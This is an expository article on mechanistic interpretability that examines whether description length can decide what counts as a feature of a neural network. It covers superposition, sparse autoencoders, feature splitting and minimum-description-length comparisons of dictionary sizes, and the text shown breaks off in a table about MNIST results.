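# Description length as a criterion for what counts as a feature of a neural network

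## Sparse dictionaries and description length: the background

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking it into pieces that people can understand one at a time. These pieces are usually called features, but the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Some researchers have proposed a definition borrowed from data compression, in which a network's features are the parts that give the shortest description of its internal activity or computation. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, have described features as the simplest factorization of a network's activations. The proposal builds on the search for sparse dictionaries, a common way of looking for features, and on information theory, which measures the length of a description in bits.

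### Activations and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation for each input. In a language model, each layer produces one activation per token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions.

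In many layers each entry is the output of one neuron. Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an older vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

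In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered the explanation that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Directions that are not exactly at right angles cause interference, since reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. When features are rare, few are present at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the interference.

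In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues train a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are always present, the network represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

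How well features can be recovered also depends on the readout. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which two features share a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a readout with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes superposition in terms of coding and treats interference as distortion introduced in exchange for capacity.

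None of this defines a feature. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, but that would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that humans understand would rule out anything useful that a network has learned and nobody yet understands.

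### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list from the activations alone. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder first turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of strengths, and a decoder then turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

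$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in activation space, and the $D$ directions together form the dictionary. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of the $i$-th latent on this input. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero and makes the rest positive, so a latent is active when its strength is positive. The vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are constant offsets.

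Training minimizes a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty on codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the original recipe, $S$ is the sum of the strengths, which is easy to optimize, but researchers usually report L0, the average number of latents active on one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the two terms as complementary, with the reconstruction term keeping the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. Without the sparsity term, the SAE could spread every activation over hundreds of latents, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons were.

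*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) collects activations from a language model, trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them, and then interprets the directions the SAE has learned. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did the same with a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4000 features.

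"Features" there means the SAE's learned units, or latents, but the same word is also used for features of the network. Whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the network is the question at issue. Shi and colleagues stress that the width of the dictionary is a setting of the method, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network. They cite the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for the point that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

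### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Researchers choose the dictionary size $D$ and the sparsity level before training, and the latents depend on both. Bricken and colleagues noticed early that one broad latent in a small dictionary gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and they named this feature splitting. In their example, as Leask and colleagues recount it, a latent for text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) split into three, which responded to letters, to digits and to encoded ASCII text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more familiar example, in which a latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the general category is the one that matters to the network's behaviour.

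A larger dictionary adds information that a smaller one lacks, but it also re-divides information the smaller one already had. Leask and colleagues found this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, including eight for the same layer of GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Some of the latents lowered the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others raised the error because they duplicated what an existing latent did, and they helped only when they replaced that latent.

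The re-division does not necessarily produce simpler units. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, though the six latents are the more natural units.

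Shi and colleagues report a starker case from Makelov and colleagues, who drew data from two round clusters in a space of 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1000 latents got a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, at every penalty weight $\lambda$ up to about 7, even though the data has no finer structure for the extra latents to capture. The loss doesn't penalize dictionary size, and the analyst picks $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between squared distance and sparsity, by hand. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise people to try several. Description length is an attractive alternative because it measures the dictionary and its use in the same unit.

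### What an event costs in bits

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which of several things happened, using only 0s and 1s. Short strings are scarce. There are two of length one, four of length two, and so on, and the receiver must also be able to tell where one string ends and the next begins. An efficient code therefore reserves the short strings for common events. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, makes this exact: for any set of probabilities there is a code in which an event of probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, apart from rounding. An event with probability 1/2 costs one bit and an event with probability 1/8 costs three. The average cost is the entropy,

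$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

and if the events do occur with those probabilities, no other code has a lower average.

Take a latent that is active on 10% of tokens. "On" costs $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits and "off" costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.152$ bits, so the average is

$$0.1 \times 3.32 + 0.9 \times 0.152 = 0.469 \text{ bits per token.}$$

Over 1,000 tokens, the on/off record takes about 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for writing a 0 or 1 each time. The average can be less than one bit per token because the sender can encode the whole record at once. The figure assumes a code built for the right frequency. A sender who built the code for a latent active on only 1% of tokens would need 0.677 bits per token. The 0.469 bits also cover only whether the latent is on, so when it is, the sender must transmit its strength as well.

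By the same arithmetic, splitting the latent can increase the number of bits without changing L0. If ten narrower latents replace it, each active on 1% of tokens and never two at once, L0 stays the same because one latent is still active on 10% of tokens. But each narrow latent takes 0.081 bits per token to encode, so encoding the ten separately takes 0.81 bits, compared with 0.469 for the broad one. The split is worth making only if it saves enough bits elsewhere.

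### Two-part codes and allowed error

A receiver can decode a message only if they know the code, so an honest count has to include the cost of describing the code. This is the idea of the two-part code: first send a model, then send the data encoded with the model's help. Grünwald writes the total as

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis, or model, and $D$ here stands for the data (not the dictionary size). His standard example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to transmit, while a polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors and has so many coefficients that nothing is saved. The shortest total usually lies somewhere between.

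Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the analyst chooses the model with the shortest total description length. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, together with the two-part code. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) state it broadly as the idea that the best explanation of a set of data is its shortest description.

Classical MDL is lossless: the receiver recovers the data exactly. Activations are lists of real numbers, which would take unlimited bits to send exactly, so a description of them has to allow some distortion. In *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), the sender transmits the decoder once and then the latent strengths for each activation, and the receiver's copy must stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error or to how much worse the network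 predicts text when the copies replace the real activations. The best SAE is the one that meets the tolerance with the fewest total bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues have also counted the bits for real SAEs, but an invented two-dimensional layer is enough to show the mechanism.

Suppose activations are two-dimensional, each lies close to one of four directions, and 8 bits are precise enough for any single number. Without a dictionary, the sender transmits both coordinates of each activation, which takes 16 bits. With a dictionary, the sender first transmits the four directions, at 16 bits each, and then only a direction label and a strength for each activation. Suppose also that each of the four directions is, on closer inspection, a pair of slightly different directions used equally often, so that a dictionary of eight is also possible.

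| Directions in the dictionary | Bits sent once | Bits per activation | Total for 10 activations | Total for 1,000 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 16 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 164 | 10,064 |
| 8 | 128 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 238 | 11,128 |

Sending the dictionary of four doesn't save bits with ten activations, but it does with eleven or more, and with 1,000 it saves more than a third. The dictionary of eight always takes more bits in total than the dictionary of four. L0 is the same for both, because each uses exactly one latent per activation.

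If the tolerance is tightened until the gap between the two members of a pair matters, a sender using four directions has to add a small sideways correction to each activation. If each correction takes 6 bits, the total for 1,000 activations rises to 16,064 bits and the four directions save nothing. The dictionary of eight needs no correction, so its total stays at 11,128 bits, which is now the shorter of the two. The activations are the same as before, but the tighter tolerance has raised the best number of directions from four to eight. The 8 bits per number are also a choice. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a two-part code for a neural network requires rounding the parameters to some precision, and that this precision affects the trade-off.

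Grünwald acknowledges a related weakness. A model's probabilities determine the code for the data given that model, but nothing so definite determines the code for the models themselves, and different codes can favour different models. Later versions of MDL remove much of this freedom in choosing a code when the candidates are finitely many well-behaved statistical models, but some of it returns when there are infinitely many. The selected model may also become more complex as the amount of data grows, which the table shows on a tiny scale.

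He also warns against assuming that the model MDL selects is true. MDL is a method for finding regularities in data, and it doesn't assume that any of the candidate models generated the data. That is a strength for someone who wants to predict or compress, but an interpretability researcher also wants to find the parts that the network works with, and activations contain regularities from the input text as well as from the network that processed it.

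The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether the shortest description, rather than someone's choice of settings, determines how fine-grained the features are, such as "punctuation" or "comma". The second is whether it finds units the network itself uses or only a compact way of writing down its activations.

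## The proposal that features are the simplest factorization of activations

Interpretability researchers first stated the criterion explicitly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of short, informal notes. In one note, Trenton Bricken and five colleagues asked whether a single definition could determine both what a feature is and how many features a dictionary should contain. They proposed that features are "the simplest factorization of the activations", with simplicity measured as information. The number of features would then be the size of the dictionary in that factorization.

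### Earlier ways of guessing the number

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had met the same problem in 2022 and describe their attempt to solve it in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture is an AI safety company). They made artificial activations by adding up a few directions from a known list with twice as many directions as the space had dimensions. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. They then trained SAEs on these activations and checked whether the latents matched the list.

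Their score for this is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true direction $\mathbf{g}_j$, one finds the most similar learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and then averages over the $G$ true directions:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\max_{i}\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{g}_j).$$

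The score ignores every latent that is not the best match for some true direction, so surplus latents barely lower it. SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as there are true directions recovered almost all of those directions. The score is therefore useful for checking that the true directions are somewhere in the dictionary, but it is a poor way to count them.

A real network comes with no list of true features to check against, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for signs of the right dictionary size that could be seen without one. On the artificial data, latents that never became active began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the sparsity penalty too strong. As the penalty increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over a range of values and then jumped, and recovery of the true features was good within the flat range. They also compared dictionaries of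 different sizes, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A dictionary agreed most with larger ones when it had the true size.

None of this gave a clear answer for a small six-layer language model. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive latents, the losses had no obvious peak to indicate the right size, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different latents. One author later suspected that the team had trained these SAEs too briefly. He also regretted publishing a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features for a model with 256-dimensional activations, because many readers took it too seriously.

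### Total information

The proposal from Anthropic replaces these separate signs with one quantity. Put the activations in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, one activation per row, and approximate it as a product of two matrices:

$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{S}\mathbf{D}.$$

Each row of $\mathbf{D}$ is a direction in the dictionary (the plain letter $D$ still stands for the number of directions). Each row of $\mathbf{S}$ is the sparse code for one activation. It gives the strength of every direction in that activation, and most of these strengths are zero.

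To measure the information, Bricken and colleagues sort the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins. They use the fraction of entries in a bin as the probability of each entry there, and from it calculate the entry's surprisal, the number of bits needed to encode it. They call the sum of the surprisals across both matrices the total information.

A hypothetical example shows how the number of directions affects the total description length. Suppose each activation has 32 numbers and uses three directions from a dictionary of 64. Recording which entries of $\mathbf{S}$ are zero takes about 17.5 bits per activation, and the strengths of the three active directions take up to 6.6 bits each. If the dictionary grows to 128 directions and each activation still uses three, the record of zeros rises to about 20.5 bits because there are more possible positions for the active directions.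 $\mathbf{D}$ also gains 2,048 entries. But if the larger dictionary lets each activation use only two directions, the record of zeros falls to about 14.9 bits, and there is one fewer strength to record. Over enough activations, these savings exceed the bits needed to describe the additional directions.

The measure is crude. One histogram covers all of $\mathbf{S}$, so a latent active on every tenth token and one active on every ten-thousandth share a code that is optimal for neither. The largest entry in any of the experiments sets the range of the bins, so one run with an unusually large entry makes the measurement coarser for all of them. Bricken and colleagues expected to change the exact formula as their work continued.

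Total information also leaves out the reconstruction error, which is plotted separately. One factorization is clearly simpler than another only if it takes fewer bits without a larger error.

### The bounce

They tested the measure on data whose structure they knew. They generated sparse vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. To recover the original vectors from the projections, they used a classical form of dictionary learning. It alternates between finding sparse codes for a given dictionary, using a penalty on the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty), and finding the best dictionary for those codes. They repeated this for many dictionary sizes and penalty weights, and plotted each solution's squared error against its total information.

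As the dictionary grew to the true number of factors, the solutions moved towards the corner of the plot where both error and information are low, then "bounced" away as it grew further. Solutions with the correct number of factors made up the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other solution beat them on both error and information. The MMCS was also highest at that dictionary size.

If the dictionary is too small, some true directions are missing, and an activation that contains one of them needs either several substitutes or a larger error. Once every true direction is present, further directions don't improve the reconstruction, but they still add entries to both matrices. The turn is sharp because every activation is an exact sum of directions from a finite list.

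Anthropic suggested that bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The argument is that, if activations had no preferred number of factors, one would expect larger dictionaries to trade bits against error smoothly. A turn at one particular dictionary size would therefore come from the activations, not from the choice of settings.

The experiment cannot provide that evidence. Its data came from a fixed number of separate factors, so it shows only that total information can reveal the correct number when one exists. It doesn't test the cases that make counting hard in a language model, such as whether punctuation in general counts as a feature alongside commas and question marks. Another note in the same collection, by Chris Olah and Josh Batson, considers features arranged around a circle, like the possible orientations of a curve in an image.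 The sensible number of separate units for such features may depend on how finely the network needs to distinguish the angles.

Even if real activations showed a bounce, the simplest factorization could describe them correctly and still contain units that the network never uses. Classical dictionary learning can search for the best sparse code at a length that the network's next layer cannot match. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, five months later, Anthropic worried that such methods might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. This was one reason for switching to SAEs, whose encoder does roughly what a layer of the network could do.

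### What happened with a language model

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer network, which was a favourable setting in which to look for a bounce. The researchers chose it partly because such a small model probably has fewer true features, so a dictionary of manageable size might cover them. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and began by looking for an information-based measure to identify the best SAE.

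They did not find one. Total information did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. Some SAEs with an L0 in the hundreds had a low reconstruction error and less total information than sparser SAEs with a higher error. Anthropic instead inspected latents by hand, counted how often they were active, checked the reconstruction error and tested methods on toy models. The researchers hoped for an abstract definition, such as the one based on information, but wrote that they had "not yet seen compelling signs of life for this on real data".

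A dense code can be shorter if the error counts towards the total, as a rough calculation shows. Each activation has 512 numbers, so halving the typical error in each number saves 512 bits per activation, provided the receiver needs the error to fine precision. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, identifying an active latent takes 12 bits and giving its strength takes perhaps another 8. Halving the error therefore shortens the total if it requires no more than about 25 extra active latents.

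This counts against total information as a practical guide, but it is not quite a test for a bounce, because the SAEs in the example differ in their error, while the bounce concerns which dictionary sizes do best at a given error. A defender of the definition could also reply that the formula was wrong, or that the dense code is the right answer and this network's features aren't sparse. The second reply would make the definition useless for Bricken and colleagues' purpose of finding parts that people can understand one at a time.

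Nobody seems to have published a bounce for language-model activations since, though informal notes could easily contain one. Ayonrinde and colleagues later found a dictionary size that gives the shortest description, but for images of handwritten digits.

One plausible reason is that language has a long tail of rare things to represent. Suppose that a new direction of 512 numbers takes about 4,100 bits to describe and saves 20 bits each time it is used. Adding it shortens the total description after about 205 uses. Among a million activations, it has to be useful on about one in 5,000, but among 8 billion, one in 39 million is enough. If there is always something rarer to add, the best dictionary size depends on how much text the researchers collected, and the curves don't have to turn sharply at any particular size.

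Anthropic's view of the question had also shifted by October. Its researchers conjectured that there is an idealized set of features grouped in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes them more coarsely. If so, getting the number exactly right matters less. They also considered that some features might be continuous families with no unique description as a finite list, in which case the "correct number of features" might not be well-defined.

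They still argued that many of their latents were real, using evidence that total information does not reflect. One latent was active mostly on text in Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing the latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second network, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first latent. Across a whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Agreement between two networks trained on the same text could still come partly from the text. The effect on predictions is better evidence that the network uses the latent's direction, because the SAE was trained without using those predictions.

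### Older uses of description length

The idea that a good representation is economical is much older than this research. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input to reduce redundancy, so that the brain does not keep signalling what it could have predicted. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary on photographs of natural scenes by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on active coefficients. The learned directions were small oriented edges, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their objective has the same form as an SAE's loss, and neither has a term for the size of the dictionary.

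In *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, Hinton and Zemel (1993) explicitly trained autoencoders to minimize description length, which they measured as the information needed to describe both the code and the reconstruction error. Their objective therefore counts the error in bits too, whereas Bricken and colleagues treated it as a separate quantity.

A short description need not be sparse, however. Zemel and Hinton's companion paper, *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, used the same principle to obtain highly redundant codes, in which many units respond together to represent one quantity. Such a code can be short if the sender and receiver both know the pattern in which the units respond. Sparse codes are short under total information because a histogram that treats each entry separately gives the most common value, zero, a very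 short code length. The preference for sparsity comes from the choice of coding scheme, which the word "simplest" does not specify.

The closest precedent comes from image processing. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, set out to choose the dictionary size by description length, and they counted all three parts of the message:

$$L = L(\text{error}) + L(\text{coefficients}) + L(\text{dictionary}).$$

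For the coefficients, the sender states how many of the $D$ directions are active, then which ones, then their signs and sizes. If $k$ are active, stating which ones takes $\log_2 \binom{D}{k}$ bits. In one typical run, this took more bits than stating their sizes. For the dictionary, Ramírez and Sapiro predict each pixel of a direction from its neighbours, which tend to be similar, and send only the difference. They also make the dictionary more precise when there is more data. With $n$ image patches, they round its entries to steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each entry takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits more than it would at a step of one.

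This is easier with images than with activations. A pixel in a digital image is a whole number, so the sender can transmit the remaining error exactly, and nobody has to choose how much error to allow. Activations have no natural smallest step, and there is no reason to expect neighbouring entries to be similar. Even with images, Ramírez and Sapiro set a few constants by hand, including the rounding step for the coefficients, although they call their method parameter-free.

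Others have continued this line of work with simpler proxies for a dictionary's description length. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, penalize the largest coefficient each direction takes anywhere in the data, so a direction disappears unless it is useful somewhere. They interpret this penalty as the description length of the model. In their tests on small image patches, the penalty left fewer than a tenth of the available directions in use.

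The most telling result on whether features can be counted comes from a small comparison in which Ramírez and Sapiro tried three ways of searching for the shortest description, using a single photograph of boats. The first started from a large dictionary trained on many images and removed its least-used directions. The second started from nothing and added one direction at a time until the description stopped getting shorter. The third was a faster version of the second.

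| Search | Directions kept | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Start large and remove | 170 | 5.13 |
| Start empty and add | 34 | 5.19 |
| Start empty and add, faster version | 20 | 5.22 |

The raw image takes 8 bits per pixel, so all three dictionaries compress it well. Their description lengths differ by less than 2%, although the largest dictionary has more than eight times as many directions as the smallest. Applied strictly, the principle still favours the dictionary with 170 directions, because the difference between 5.13 and 5.22 bits per pixel is more than 20,000 bits on an image of 512 by 512 pixels. But a slightly different code for the coefficients could easily change the lengths by 2%, and each search stopped when its own small steps could no longer improve the solution. The choice of dictionary hardly matters for compressing a photograph, but it determines whether one counts 170,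 34 or 20 features.

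## Counting the bits of a sparse code: active latents against dictionary size

A claim that features are the "simplest" factorization must specify which code measures simplicity. Ayonrinde and colleagues narrow the choice by asking what people need from an explanation. Their framework, MDL-SAE, combines the two-part code and its error tolerance with the requirement that people be able to understand each latent without reference to the others, which limits the codes the sender may use.

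### An SAE as a message to a friend

Ayonrinde and colleagues picture the two-part code as a message to a friend, and treat the decoder and the latent strengths together as the explanation. The number of bits needed to send the decoder doesn't grow with the number of activations, so they ignore it when data is plentiful. They call an SAE $\varepsilon$-MDL-optimal if it meets the tolerance $\varepsilon$ with the fewest bits.

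Bricken and colleagues plotted error and information separately, so they could not always rank two SAEs. If we set a tolerance for error, we can reject the SAEs that exceed it and compare the rest by information alone.

Bricken and colleagues proposed a definition of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues make the more modest claim that the shorter of two explanations is preferable, all else equal, and they do not guarantee that the latents are the true factors behind the activations.

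### Independent additivity

A short message can still be unreadable. A compressed file is short, but nobody can say what its 500th bit means without the rest of the file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call independent additivity. If a code $\mathbf{z} = \sum_i \mathbf{z}_i$ is the sum of the contributions of single latents, and $e(\cdot)$ is the explanation of a code, then

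$$e(\mathbf{z}) \approx \sum_i e(\mathbf{z}_i).$$

Explaining the whole code means explaining each active latent and combining the explanations. The adjectives in "the big blue bouncy ball" work this way, since each adds to the description without changing what the others mean.

Researchers require each latent to have a meaning that doesn't depend on the others because human memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 312 million pairs, and far more sets of three or four. If the meaning of a latent depended on which others were active, an analyst would have to learn those combinations as well. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it or by changing its strength and watching the network's output, and both methods depend on the latent having a meaning of its own.

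A linear decoder meets the condition in rebuilding the activations, because the copy is a sum of one vector per active latent. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude it because one latent's effect on the copy could depend on all the others. They also argue that an analyst who changes one latent can understand the effect without knowing the other latents. This claim is less secure because the later layers of the network are nonlinear, so two changes made together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, even if the decoder is linear.

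The condition also settles how to count. The description length of a code has to be the sum of the description lengths of its latents, and each latent costs the entropy of its own distribution of strengths:

$$\text{DL}(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_i H(p_i).$$

The sender may use a latent's rarity to shorten the code, but may not use the tendency of two latents to appear together unless one can be active only if the other is. The resulting code can be longer than the best possible one, so the criterion is description length among codes that people can read piece by piece, rather than among all codes.

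### What one active latent costs

Suppose that the sender knows nothing about how often each latent is active. For every active latent, the sender transmits its position in the dictionary, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its strength, at a precision of $B$ bits. With $L_0$ latents active on average, an activation takes at most about

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits.}$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this bound to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has about 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on an average token. They allow 7 bits for each strength (8 bits less the sign, since strengths are never negative). Each active latent takes $7 + 14.6 = 21.6$ bits, so 65 of them take 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at the same precision takes $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits.

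They also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, which has a separate latent for every possible activation, so that $L_0$ is 1. The SAE's training text came in sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and picking out one of the $50{,}257^{128}$ possible sequences takes about 1,999 bits. They report 13,993 bits per token for this code. They confirmed to a reader that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, but their own bound adds the 7 bits for the strength, which gives 2,006. With that correction, the SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but its advantage over the one-latent code shrinks from a factor of ten to about 30%.

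The comparison with raw activations is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The SAE's reconstructions explain 93% of the variance in the activations, while 5,376 bits give a nearly exact copy. If 7% of the variance can be left unexplained, the raw numbers can be rounded much more coarsely. If the 768 numbers are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a rounding step of about 0.92 standard deviations produces that error and requires about 2.2 bits per number, or 1,670 bits per token. The total is lower if some directions vary much more than others.

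The SAE's figure is also too high, because the bound includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the active latents, an order the receiver doesn't need. Sending them as an unordered set, as Ramírez and Sapiro did for images, saves $\log_2 65! \approx 302$ bits and brings the total to about 1,100. Strictly, independent additivity requires the sender to record separately whether each latent is on or off, but this makes little difference here. If all the latents were equally common, the separate records would take 652 bits, compared with 647 for the set, and unequal frequencies would lower the 652.

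| What the sender transmits for each token | Variance left unexplained | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, 7 bits per number | almost none | 5,376 |
| One latent out of one per possible sequence | none | 2,006 |
| Raw activation, rounded coarsely | 7% | about 1,670 |
| 65 latents from the SAE, as an ordered list | 7% | 1,405 |
| 65 latents from the SAE, as an unordered set | 7% | about 1,100 |

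At equal error, the SAE shortens the description by a sixth to a third, less than the roughly three quarters that the first comparison suggested.

### The price of a wider dictionary

The bound puts the number of active latents and the size of the dictionary on one scale. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the position of every active latent. At the same error and precision, the doubled dictionary therefore gives a shorter code only if the new number of active latents, $L_0'$, satisfies

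$$\frac{L_0'}{L_0} < \frac{B + \log_2 D}{B + \log_2 D + 1}.$$

This trade-off follows from Ayonrinde and colleagues' bound, though they don't work it out. For the GPT-2 SAE the right-hand side is $21.6/22.6$, so doubling the dictionary is worthwhile only if L0 falls by more than about 4.4%, from 65 to below about 62.1. If the sender transmits an unordered set, each position takes fewer bits, so the extra bit is a larger proportional increase and L0 has to fall by about 6%.

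Widening the dictionary adds few bits per active latent by this measure. Ten doublings would take it from 25,000 latents to about 25.6 million, and the code would be shorter if L0 fell below about 44.

### Why L0 alone favours memorized examples

An analyst who minimizes L0 at a fixed error and ignores the $\log_2 D$ term has no reason to stop widening the dictionary. A wider dictionary can contain everything in a narrower one, plus directions that stand for frequent combinations, so the lowest achievable L0 never rises with width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent, but is completely uninteresting. A real dictionary close to this limit would resemble a list of examples, and encoding an activation would mean looking up the nearest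 one.

Counting bits removes the automatic advantage that a wider dictionary has under L0. For a dictionary of 1,000 directions, with two active at a time and 7-bit strengths, the bound is $2 \times (7 + 9.97) = 33.9$ bits. To represent the same combinations with one active latent, a dictionary needs a direction for each of a million ordered pairs at each of 128 ratios between the two strengths, or 128 million directions. Picking one takes 26.9 bits and its strength takes 7, so the total is still 33.9 bits even though L0 has halved. The wider dictionary gives a shorter code only if many of those combinations never occur and can be left out.

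As a dictionary grows, it would probably gain the most useful combinations first. Early doublings might lower L0 by 20% each and later ones by 2%. The number of bits would then fall until a doubling lowers L0 by only about 4 or 5%, and rise after that.

Such a minimum need not exist, however. A code of $R$ bits can produce at most $2^R$ different reconstructions, so one could build a dictionary with a separate latent for each and pick the right one in $R$ bits. Imitating the GPT-2 SAE this way would take $2^{1405}$ latents and use the same number of bits per token as the SAE itself. A dictionary that stored a billion training activations would need only about 30 bits per token to pick one. Its disadvantages are the bits needed to send the dictionary, which the bound omits, and its errors on activations it has not stored. If a test includes neither, description length will still reward memorization.

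### The minimum for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a minimum with SAEs trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set the tolerance $\varepsilon$.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent strengths more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance.
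4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths, including zero, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. The analyst sets the average number of active latents, but a single image can use more or fewer. They typically trained each SAE for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the error on test images stopped falling, and stopped early if the SAE began to overfit. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each active latent's strength to about 5 bits changed the error by roughly 0.0001, about as much as the error varied among the SAEs they compared.

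Description length did have a minimum, and the latents looked different on either side of it:

| Dictionary | Where most of the bits go | What the latents look like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many latents active | strengths | small fragments of digits, or diffuse patterns spread over the image |
| Intermediate | strengths and positions in balance | longer strokes that several digits share |
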